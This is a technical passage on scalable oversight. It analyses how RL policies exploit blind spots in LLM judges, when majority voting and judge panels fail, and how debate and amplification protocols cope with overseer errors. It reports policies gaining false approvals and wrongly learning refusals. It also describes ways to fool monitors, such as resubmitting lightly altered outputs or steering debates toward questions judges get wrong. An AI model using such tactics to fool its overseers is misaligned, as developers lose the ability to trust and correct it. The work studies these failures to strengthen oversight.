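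The stronger judge also took more optimization to fool. Wang measured how far each policy had moved, in KL divergence, when the judge's false approval rate had risen 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. The 0.5B policy had moved 5.0–7.3 nats against the 3B judge, and the 1.5B policy had moved 13.5–15.8 nats against the 7B judge in the two runs with data. All of these distances exceed the 3.9 nats needed to move entirely into a region of density 2%. They can't be used to estimate the size of the judges' blind spots, though, because the divergence also increases when a policy becomes more consistent.

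These blind spots were large. The weakest judge in the table approved 45% of wrong answers from the start, and almost 80% of the policy's early training answers were wrong. More than a third of its early answers were therefore wrong but approved, so the policy didn't have to search for a rare region where the judge failed.

The wrongly approved answers had no obvious marker either. Of 220 that Wang examined, 127 used a wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. They weren't unusually long. In one, every step was correct until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A filter for odd-looking answers would catch hardly any of these, but it could catch every pattern in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

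That makes the errors look more like a hard-core set, but judges shared them to different degrees. A Llama judge was hardly more likely to approve wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge than other wrong answers. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often. Judges of 7–8 billion parameters from three model families also differed widely in how much the policies could fool them. At least some of the errors must therefore be specific to particular judges, and a better judge using similar compute could avoid them.

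The final rates of 47% and 54% depend on where Wang set the threshold, and a stricter one would have given lower figures. Their closeness to 50% therefore doesn't show that the 7B judge had been reduced to guessing. The policies also received a graded score instead of a yes or no, which gave them more information about how close they were to approval.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

In Yue and Vance's most striking result, a policy learned to avoid a region, rather than enter one, because the judge wrongly rejected correct answers. Their training questions included twelve that Llama could already answer about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. A strict judge rejected eleven of its twelve correct answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it could answer before. It could still answer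 most of them, getting 94% of the refused capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked that reply.

To show that the twelve verdicts were responsible, they built a grader that copied a judge's rejections at a lenient setting, where the judge approved as many answers as an answer key would. They then changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals when the grader approved all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all.

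The usual summary figures barely reflected this. The models that had lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of new questions, compared with 8% for the models that had kept it. They scored 71.4 out of 100 overall, compared with 74.1, and their best run scored nearly as high as the worst run among the models that had kept the category. The ordinary test contained only 11 former-state capitals that the model had been able to name, too few to change an average over 750 questions much.

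The policy also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than its judge did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained against that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

The category made up twelve of the 750 training questions, or 1.6%, which is about the density of H in the running example. The policy still learned where this blind spot was and treated all of it alike. It could do this because a question's wording reveals whether it belongs to the category.

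Yue and Vance compare different errors by dividing each one's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for approvals assigned by a hash, 0.09 for wrong answers that one judge approved but others didn't, and 0.26 for wrong answers that every judge approved. It was 0.67 for approving long answers and 0.77–0.87 for rejecting certain visible types of question. The more easily a model can recognize where the errors fall, the more of their effect carries over to new questions.

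Wrongful approvals can carry over in the same way, but the evidence is weaker. On one dataset, models became more willing to answer new questions for which their own judge would have approved a wrong answer and another judge would not. The effect was roughly a quarter to a third as large as on the training questions.

Yue and Vance suggest counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the policy's refusals by kind afterwards. This would have exposed the loss on questions about capitals at once. But it works only if someone thinks of the right categories, and a hard-core set needn't match any category. Choosing a different judge may not help, since a majority vote of five judges caused the same loss.

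### How far these results reach

The four experiments cover a narrow range of systems. Lyu and colleagues trained only Qwen models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, as did Wang. Yue and Vance used models with 7–8 billion parameters for their main results. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model and saw the same pattern, but on the same arithmetic task and with errors they had planted themselves.

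The wider literature has similar limits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters. This matters because model families react differently to the same flaw. One study they cite fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples showed cheating. Two Qwen models then cheated during reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size hardly did.

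Natural flaws don't always lead to exploitation, either. The survey describes a training run against programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the reward, but the share of false approvals didn't grow over 800 steps and accuracy on other tests didn't suffer.

Newer judges may also have fewer of the flaws that are easiest to study. Lyu and colleagues tried their 14 patterns on a 27-billion-parameter judge from 2026. It accepted one pattern on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never, so the researchers didn't train a policy against it. Judges like this may still approve plausible mistakes like those Wang found, which a list of known tricks can't measure.

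Almost all of the judges were at least as large as the policies they trained. Wang's one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as its policy, so it wasn't a clear case of a weak overseer checking a strong policy, which is where the earlier proof gives no protection. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks.

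## Asking the same question again: what votes correct and what they leave

A language model samples its words at random, so an overseer built on one may give different verdicts on the same output. Developers can run the overseer several times and follow the majority. Whether that helps depends on how its errors are spread across inputs, which the average failure rate doesn't measure.

Let e(x) be the probability that a single call is wrong about input x. The failure rate is the average of e(x) over D. If the calls are independent once x is fixed, a vote of three fails on x with probability 3e(x)² − 2e(x)³, the probability that at least two calls are wrong. The table gives the failure rates of five overseers, each of which is always right outside the inputs described.

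| Error probability of one call | 1 call | 3 calls | 11 calls | 101 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every input | 1% | 0.03% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50% on 2% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% on 1% of inputs | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% on 2% of inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 40% on 2% of inputs | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The first three overseers start with the same failure rate, but voting helps only the first. On the inputs where the other two fail, one is wrong half the time and the other is always wrong, so a majority vote is wrong as often as a single answer. In the last two rows, which differ only in e(x) on the same 2% of inputs, 101 votes nearly eliminate the errors when e(x) is 40% but make them almost certain when it is 60%.

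Liu (2026) explains in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that repetition favours whichever answer is already likelier on a given input. As the number of votes grows without limit, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which e(x) is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half.

The failure rate can also fall and then rise as calls are added. Suppose an overseer errs 20% of the time on a tenth of inputs and 55% of the time on another 2%. Its failure rate is 3.1% with one call, 2.2% with three and 1.4% with eleven. With eleven calls, voting has fixed nearly all the errors on the easier inputs, but further calls still add errors on the harder ones, so the rate rises to 1.7% with 101 calls and approaches 2%. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need? (2024)* derives the same pattern from a mixture of easy and hard questions. Liu cites two cases with real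 models. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew, and GPT-4-Turbo became slightly less accurate with more votes when it judged an AI adviser's arguments.

### How much real judges gain

In practice the gains from voting are often small. *Same Scores, Different Decisions (2026)* tests four models on legal documents. On a set of 30 targets, voting over three identical calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting over calls made under three different conditions raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points on the same set, but lowered it by 1.02 points for one model on 93 other targets. Voting corrected some wrong answers but also outvoted some correct ones.

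Before paying for many calls, developers can estimate the most they could gain from voting. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, proves that a vote of three can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two calls disagree. For yes/no verdicts, developers can calculate this limit without an answer key, since two calls disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, two calls at a low temperature, which makes sampling less random, disagreed on about 0.6% of examples. After allowing for sampling error, Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 percentage points from a vote of three.

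With an answer key, two calls per example can also show that voting must help. Three votes are sure to beat one if pairs of verdicts with exactly one correct are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The ratio is 198 for an overseer that errs 1% of the time on every input. It is exactly 2 for an overseer that flips a coin on some inputs and is always right on the rest, so that overseer just misses the condition.

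Voting corrects more errors when sampling is more random. On one task, taking five votes changed Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy by −0.06 points at temperature 0.2 and by +2.57 points at temperature 2.0. But the higher temperature also made a single call less accurate, so part of that gain only made up for errors it had introduced.

### A vote is an overseer too

Nothing so far rules out removing the errors in a hard-core set by voting. In the running example, an overseer within the smaller budget s′ can be right on up to 55% of H. If it were right 55% of the time on every input in H, a majority vote over about 540 calls would cut its error rate on H to 1%.

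The lemma rules this out by assuming that every overseer within the budget s errs on at least 1% of D. The vote is itself an overseer, about 540 times as large as a single call. The committee in the lemma's proof has about 1,800 members, ignoring constant factors, so 540 calls to an overseer within the smaller budget s′ still fit within s.

Suppose a single call has a failure rate of 1.2%. On inputs where it errs at most 45% of the time, the vote reduces errors by a factor of at least 45, leaving errors on less than 0.03% of D. The vote must still err on 1% of D, so nearly all its errors must come from inputs where a single call errs more than 45% of the time, and those inputs must make up at least 0.97% of D.

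The randomness of the calls offers no way around the floor, since random draws do no better on average than the best fixed ones.

A tighter limit applies to short votes. If 101 calls fit within s′, their majority is also right on at most 55% of H. An overseer with the same edge on every input in H can then have an edge of at most about 0.6 percentage points. An overseer could still be right on 55% of H if it always got the same 55% of the inputs right and the rest wrong, but voting would then change nothing.

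The difference between an average edge and a steady one matters for the artificial functions that show the lemma's loss of budget is unavoidable. The small table that matches Kumar's coin tosses about 55% of the time gets the same entries wrong on every call, so repeating it doesn't improve accuracy. That requires a different overseer, as in the boosting proof.

In the checklist example from Blanc and colleagues, an overseer that reads one random item has a small but steady edge over guessing. At its typical accuracy of 50.4%, a majority vote would need about 85,000 fresh calls to reach 99% accuracy, while an overseer that read each of the 10,000 items once would be certain of the answer.

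The assumption sets no limit beyond the budget s, so enough votes might succeed. But turning an edge of 0.1 percentage points into 99% accuracy takes about 1.35 million calls, and no number of calls helps where e(x) is one half or more.

### What disagreement reveals

Even when voting can't correct an error, repeated calls may show where it is. If the overseer's verdict on an input is effectively a coin flip, ten fresh verdicts will differ 99.8% of the time, since the chance that all ten match is 1 in 512. Ten verdicts on an input that the overseer always misjudges will all match, so repeated calls don't reveal that error.

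Suppose that on each call the overseer in the running example flips a fair coin for every output in H and errs independently with probability 0.2% on every other output. In a batch of one million, ten calls per output give mixed verdicts on almost all of the 20,000 outputs in H and on about 19,400 others. If the developer keeps only the outputs with at least three verdicts on each side, about 17,800 from H remain and about one from outside, so the developer can find most of H without knowing any of the right answers.

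But the lemma also allows an overseer that is always right on half of the inputs in H and always wrong on the other half. Asking this overseer the same question ten times gives the same answer each time and reveals nothing. Repeated calls can therefore make a hard-core set easy to find for one overseer but fail to reveal it for another.

Real judges show both kinds of behaviour. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the task, but the rate varied widely between tasks. One judge gave the same verdict every time on 28% of tasks and the other on 34%, while on the least stable task the rate was 56% (ties counted as a third option). The pairs were deliberately close in quality and the order of the answers varied, so verdicts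 may be more stable on ordinary work. Still, instability also appears in larger tests. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots.

Yagubyan also found that a majority vote needed eleven calls, on average, to match the judge's own 50-call verdict 95% of the time. That makes the result repeatable, which is useful for a leaderboard, but the study had no right answers to compare it with. If e(x) is 60%, the eleven calls help to recover the wrong verdict.

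A judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts across runs (a reliability above 0.95) but strongly favored the answer in one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an judge without position bias would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points and Gemini by 12.5. All the tests ran at temperature 0, which makes consistent verdicts easier to get. Swapping the two answers exposed a bias that repeating the identical question would have missed.

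### Unanimous approval and repeated submission

A developer who worries mainly about false approvals could require all ten calls to approve. An output on which each call is a coin flip then passes, on average, once in 1,024 tries. In the batch of one million, false approvals in H fall from about 5,000 to about ten.

Requiring unanimity also rejects nearly all 10,000 good outputs in H, twice as many as a single call does. Outside H, the overseer would reject about 2% of the good outputs instead of 0.2%. This may be acceptable for an agent's riskiest commands, but it amounts to refusing any work that the overseer can't judge. If the overseer makes the same errors in H on every call, unanimity doesn't help, because all ten calls approve the same bad outputs.

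The policy can benefit from the same randomness if it may resubmit a rejected output. A bad output on which each call is a coin flip has a 97% chance of being approved within five tries. Even an overseer with a 1% error rate on every output has a 50% chance of approving a given bad output within 69 tries. If ten calls must all approve each submission, a 50% chance takes about 710 tries for the coin-flip output, and far more than any policy could attempt against the overseer with the 1% error rate. Developers could instead store the first verdict and return it whenever the same output is resubmitted, but a policy can get a new verdict by changing a comment or a variable name.

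Voting can also make a flaw easier to learn. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, policies exploited a planted programming word when it won approval for wrong answers 80% of the time, but not at 50%. If a pattern fools a judge on 60% of calls for every output that contains it, a majority vote over 101 calls approves those outputs 98% of the time. A developer who adds votes to reduce noise could therefore lead a policy to exploit a pattern it would not have learned from single calls. If the pattern worked on only 40% of calls, the same vote would remove nearly all of the reward for using it.

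### Reliability amplification

Christiano's 2016 proposal for reliability amplification applies voting to whole AI agents. It assumes that an agent behaves like a mixture that yields an aligned agent (one that tries to do what its users want) with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The aim is to build a combination of agents that goes wrong with probability much lower than ε.

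For a single decision, the scheme draws three agents. They talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the actions it approves of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If all three agents are aligned, the result is fine. If two or more are adversaries, the scheme probably fails, but the chance of drawing that many is only about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%.

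The remaining case, with exactly one adversary, has a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would choose the adversary's a third of the time and bring the failure rate back to ε. The scheme improves on this only if the two aligned agents can recognize good proposals better than chance. If they always recognize them, the failure rate falls to the order of ε². If they sometimes do, it falls by a constant factor, and repeating the procedure may reduce it further.

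Christiano described several limits to the scheme:

- Good answers have to be able to win. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, an agent picks among them at random, and agents with good answers can't agree on any of them, the failure rate can't fall below 1%.
- The agents need similar abilities. An adversary much smarter than the others could steer the choice between their two proposals towards a failure too subtle for them to anticipate.
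- Discussion takes time that the agents could have spent on the decision.
- A long task may depend on a plan that only one agent has in mind. If the others can't carry it on, choosing that agent's first action commits the group to it for every later step.

A reader objected that the scheme assumes a small chance of failure on every input. On inputs where an agent is more likely than not to fail, combining several copies makes failure even more likely. Even a perfect vote of three raises a 60% chance of failure to 65%, and four nested rounds, with 81 agents, raise it to 90%. The reader then suggested that security amplification is meant to find and remove such inputs. On this reading, reliability amplification deals with failures that come from an agent's motivation and could occur on any input.

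That restricts it to the first row of the table. The mixture gives only the probability that a draw is bad, and if each question gets a fresh draw, e(x) is about ε everywhere. The questions in a hard-core set are themselves hard, so even an aligned agent with too little computation would do little better than guess on them.

Christiano also suggested that reinforcement learning has some built-in protection. If an overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward changes by only 0.01, so a policy should still avoid very bad actions. This is correct when the error probability is 1% for each action. But the expected reward for a bad action is off by 0.5 if the overseer approves it half the time, and by the full value of an approval if the overseer always approves it.

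### Panels of different judges

Using different judges might avoid the problem of asking one judge the same question repeatedly, if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer.

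Of 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, the best single judge on 71.8%, and independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although a developer would need some right answers to know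 which judge that was.

The effective number measures how much errors overlap, which isn't quite the same as how much voting reduces them. If an overseer flips a coin on 2% of inputs, the correlation between two calls' errors is about 0.49. Nine calls are then worth 1.8 votes by this formula, but a vote of nine fails exactly as often as one call.

Attempts to make the judges' errors less similar had little effect. New wording, a different order of the labels and a higher temperature all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Judges from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different companies, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes from the votes,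 closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

The 51 items that every judge got wrong, together with 51 that every judge got right, form a set on which each of the nine judges is right exactly half the time. This looks like a hard-core set for the panel, but a hard-core set in the full sense must be hard for every overseer within a budget, not only for these nine. Just over half of the wrong answers on the 51 missed items were "contradiction", although this was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items, so a judge that corrected for this habit might do better. People also disagree on some items, and the majority opinion on those may not be a truth that a better judge would find.

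A panel can improve average accuracy and still keep a blind spot. Yue and Vance combined five judges into a panel that accepted an answer if at least three of them did, and set the thresholds so that the panel accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers. The panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than each single judge did, with an AUROC of 0.96 for the Qwen model (single judges scored 0.90–0.94) and 0.90 for Llama (0.82–0.87).

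The panel nevertheless rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and ten of Llama's. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the other former-state capitals it had known, and Llama 95%. This happened because the judges shared the same doubt. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the three judges compared with it also rejected that answer 76–88% of the time.

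These were false rejections, and strict thresholds caused many of them. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold was 98%. A more lenient panel was set to approve as many wrong answers as single judges did at a looser threshold. It rejected only two and four of the twelve, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance didn't train a model with the lenient panel, so we don't know whether the category would have survived. A shared tendency to approve bad answers could get through a vote in the same way, but this experiment doesn't test that.

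### A million steps without an error

Voting works well when every question has a small error probability. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, asked GPT-4.1-mini for each move separately and got every one right.

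Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. MAKER kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution fails about 0.1% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, k = 3 would complete the puzzle only about a third of the time, but k = 4 would complete it 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

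Meyerson and colleagues state that the method requires the right answer to be the most likely one at each step. A single move with a 60% error probability would have left MAKER a 23% chance of success with a required lead of three votes (k = 3), and under 2% with a lead of ten. If 2% of the moves had been coin flips, MAKER would have had to get all of the roughly 21,000 flips right.

Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that errors were independent and equally likely at each step. To check, they ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors were random, but a sample of that size could easily miss 300 moves in the full puzzle that the model always gets wrong. The perfect solution is much stronger evidence that there were no such moves.

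Some moves were still harder than others. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers much longer than usual were wrong about 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and it kept generating text. The filter worked because these errors had a visible sign, which errors in a hard-core set need not have.

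The puzzle also doesn't meet the lemma's main assumption. A short program can compute every move, so even with a modest budget the best overseer makes no errors, δ is zero, and there is no hard-core set. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy because they wanted to test whether it could carry out instructions reliably. They left open whether tasks that require new ideas can be divided into steps that a model usually gets right.

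## Building one verdict from many sub-questions

Voting worked on the Towers of Hanoi because almost every move had a small error probability. When a verdict rests on many different questions, each added question makes it more likely that at least one lies in the hard-core set H, where voting may not help. In the running example, H has density 2%, so if the overseer faces 100 questions drawn independently from D, the chance that none lies in H is 0.98^100, or about 13%. How much the questions in H harm the final verdict depends on how it uses the answers.

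### How the error grows

The most fragile rule is parity, which asks whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. A single wrong answer reverses it, whatever the other 99 are. Kabanets and Akbari (2011), in *Hardness Amplification*, use this to prove Yao's XOR lemma, the result for which Impagliazzo first wanted hard-core sets. If at least one question lies in H, its answer looks like a coin flip to the overseer, and so does the parity, even to an overseer that knows all the other answers. If no question lies in H, the overseer may always be right. Ignoring the small advantage γ, the lowest error rate it can reach is therefore

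(1 − (1 − 2δ)^k) / 2,

where k is the number of questions.

| Questions (k) | Chance that at least one lies in H | Lowest error rate on the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 35 | 51% | 25% |
| 100 | 87% | 43% |
| 200 | 98% | 49% |

With γ at 5%, the guaranteed minimum for 100 questions drops from 43% to about 38%.

The lemma covers every overseer within a smaller budget, including one that looks at all 100 questions together without answering them one by one. Suppose a circuit guessed the parity more often than the lemma allows. It would have to beat chance in cases where some question lies in H. We could then fix the other 99 questions at values that preserve this advantage and build their answers into the circuit. This would give us a slightly larger circuit that beats chance on a single question drawn from H, which the hard-core lemma rules out.

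An overseer that errs 1% of the time on every question, independently, has exactly the same error rate on the parity as one that flips a coin on every question in H. The two differ only when they are called repeatedly on the same question. Taking a majority vote of three calls on each question cuts the first overseer's parity error from 43% to 3%, while the second's stays at 43%.

Few real verdicts are parities. A proof, for instance, is correct only if every step is. Suppose a proof has 100 sound steps, each with a 2% chance of lying in H, and the overseer approves half of the steps in H and all steps outside it. It approves the proof only 37% of the time, so the blind spot mostly causes false rejections. If one step is flawed and lies in H, the overseer approves the proof 18% of the time, about half as often as it approves the sound proof.

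A majority verdict is much less sensitive to errors. If each of 101 true answers is independently equally likely to be "yes" or "no", errors on 1% of them reverse the majority only about 5% of the time, because they matter only when the count is close. If 67 of the 101 true answers are "yes", at least 17 answers must be wrong to reverse the result.

Stacking majority votes can undo this protection. Suppose each vote of three feeds into another vote of three, and each true answer at the bottom is equally likely to be yes or no. Many of the votes then split two to one, so each layer multiplies a small error rate by about 1.5. After ten layers, a 1% error rate grows to 26%. Redundancy therefore helps only if the true answers lean clearly one way. Kabanets and Akbari mention stacked majorities of three as a substitute for parity when the aim is to make a problem harder.

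All these figures assume that the questions are independent. If H covers whole topics and the 100 questions share a topic, either all of them are in H or none are, and the parity error is about 1%. If someone can choose the questions so that at least one is always in H, the error is about 50%.

### Keeping any one judge from seeing the whole input

Splitting a task could also make an overseer safer, if the pieces are harder to misuse than the whole. Christiano proposed this in 2016 as security amplification. Unlike reliability amplification, it deals with inputs on which failure is likely, such as a trick or a threat that makes people judge badly. He preferred to measure security by how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are. If finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will encounter one in practice.

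An overseer with a hard-core set H of density 2% scores badly on this measure, because 35 random outputs have an even chance of including at least one from H.

Christiano suggests meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent process an input and no copy sees all of it. One copy might see a single word, while another might know only that a sentence consists of certain words, each represented by a copy that can answer questions about it. What a copy sees depends partly on the attacker's input and partly on what the other copies decide to pass on, so an attacker has to overcome their choices too. A new agent then learns to imitate the whole arrangement, as in iterated amplification. The method can remove weaknesses that come from human judgment, but not those that training introduces.

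Christiano worked through three kinds of weakness:

- **A magic phrase.** Suppose that the agent fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". If each copy reads one word, none has to see the phrase. The copies can also vary their own wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to get one of them to produce it.
- **An unreasonably compelling argument.** A very capable AI might write an argument that could convince people of almost anything. Reading it word by word doesn't help, because somebody still has to judge it. The copies would instead have to judge its structure, for example by asking whether a conclusion follows from two premises without unpacking all three.
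- **A broken intuition.** People make some judgments in seconds and can't explain them. An attacker could arrange for a decision to rest on one of the few that are badly wrong. Christiano hoped that changing the argument around such a judgment would make it harder to exploit.

A question in H resembles the broken intuition, because nobody working within the budget can split it into steps that settle it. But questions in H are far more common than the weaknesses Christiano hoped to remove. He thought it fair to give up on an agent that fails whenever it sees "one more", because such an agent isn't secure enough to start from.

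Christiano also described a possible obstruction to security amplification. An argument might convince the agent, a description of how the argument convinced it might convince it too, and so on without end. Such a fixed point, if found, would defeat any number of rounds of amplification. Christiano had trouble constructing a plausible example, and wasn't sure that accepting an argument that survived every such review should count as a mistake.

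A hard-core set H is a simpler obstacle. If each of 100 sub-questions independently has the same 2% chance of lying in H as the original question, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Meta-execution therefore has to make the questions easier as well as smaller.

In a later note, Christiano wrote that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. A reader objected that it amounts to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, which might not behave well as a whole. The limited evidence on people is discouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

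### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

In a May 2025 UK AISI post on systematic human error, Geoffrey Irving accepts that some human answers will be wrong and asks which conclusions still hold. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for and against a claim, and a human answers the questions they raise. The protocol assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, weighted by a distribution μ, and that which ones is unknown. Bob may choose any set of questions with total weight at most ε under μ and change the human's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε fraction of errors.

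If ε is 1.2%, the failure rate of the overseer in the running example, Bob can cover all of the overseer's errors on questions from μ, including those in H. Any claim that Alice can still defend holds wherever those errors are.

The drawback is that many true claims fail too. Bob's limit is a share of μ, so he can overwrite the answers to every question in Alice's argument if those questions make up a small enough part of μ. A hundred specific questions might make up only a billionth of it. A comment under the post gives the extreme case of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of those about all programs, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice does better when many separate lines of evidence support her claim and together cover more of μ than Bob can overwrite.

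Bob's set is far too large to write down, so Irving represents it with a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, taken at the start. Whenever the debate needs an answer from the human, the protocol first asks Cliff whether to reject the question, then resets him to clear his memory. Random questions from μ test whether Cliff rejects too many. Cliff must have planned for the whole debate in advance, which Irving says could be very hard.

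A more basic problem is that a computationally bounded Bob can overwrite only sets he can describe efficiently. A hard-core set can be impossible for any small circuit to recognize, as the earlier example of randomly placed bad outputs showed. If Bob is limited to small circuits, he couldn't cover such an H, so Alice's victory would no longer show that her claim survives the errors there. Irving expects some weaker guarantee to still hold for bounded debaters, but isn't confident.

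The choice of μ matters just as much because trained debaters may, as Irving warned, steer towards questions the human gets wrong. Even a little steering can greatly increase the error in a verdict built from many answers. If debaters raise the share of questions in H from 2% to 20%, ten questions are enough for a parity error of 45%, which is slightly higher than the error from 100 questions without steering. Developers could define ε on the questions that the debaters ask, but further training would change those questions.

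Wei Dai, a longtime commenter on AI alignment, raised the earlier objection that nobody can measure ε on questions without an answer key. The reply included the suggestion of using better-resourced experts, along with a way to set ε without measuring it. Developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on the task, then lower it a little. This gives the largest ε at which the protocol still does useful work, but the human's true error rate could be higher.

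### What debate theory in 2026 assumes about the judge

Much of the recent theoretical work aims to reduce how many human answers are needed to reach a verdict. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to an alleged error. The judge then checks only that step, which means reading about 23 bits for a computation with a million steps.

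The verdict now depends on one disputed step, so the error no longer grows with the length of the computation. But a debater picks that step, and the model doesn't account for a judge who gets it wrong. If each of the million steps needs a human judgment and the steps resemble D, about 20,000 of them lie in H. If Bob can recognize one of these steps, he can dispute it even when the computation is correct and win about half the time.

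*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) needs only one AI, but requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human's answers change. The AI reports what the human would say to each question, and the verifier checks a random sample. If the AI's output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of those reports must be false. With ε at 3%, 100 random checks would then find at least one false report 95% of the time.

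Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for random errors but not for shared ones, as the previous section showed. They also cite a proof that no efficient check can work for every computation. If the output depends on every answer being right, as a parity does, the verifier may have to check them all.

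*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a second protocol for robust computations, which needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε. The protocol uses the same trick as Cliff, restoring the AI to a saved state before each question so that it can't adapt its answer to the other questions. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human, about 76 answers were enough to check a computation that used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset.

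Both protocols check that the AI has reported the human's answers faithfully, and treat those answers as correct. A robust computation can tolerate some human error. Suppose a computation asks a fixed list of questions, its output stays correct with up to 3% wrong answers, and the human gets 1% wrong. The human's answers still lead to the right output, but only 2 percentage points of tolerance remain for false reports by the AI, so the verifier needs about 150 checks instead of 100 for the same 95% confidence. If the list over-represents H and the human gets 5% wrong, the human's own answers may lead to the wrong output, and the verifier can't detect this with any number of checks.

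This tolerance is more favorable to the AI than Irving's rule is to Alice. Chen and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of the questions in the computation, so an error rate of 1% makes one answer in a list of 100 wrong, whereas Bob might be able to make all 100 wrong under Irving's rule.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a verdict depends on individual answers. In its example, Alice says that most published papers support an assumption. If she claims that two thirds of the papers support it when most do not, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, one lie may be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

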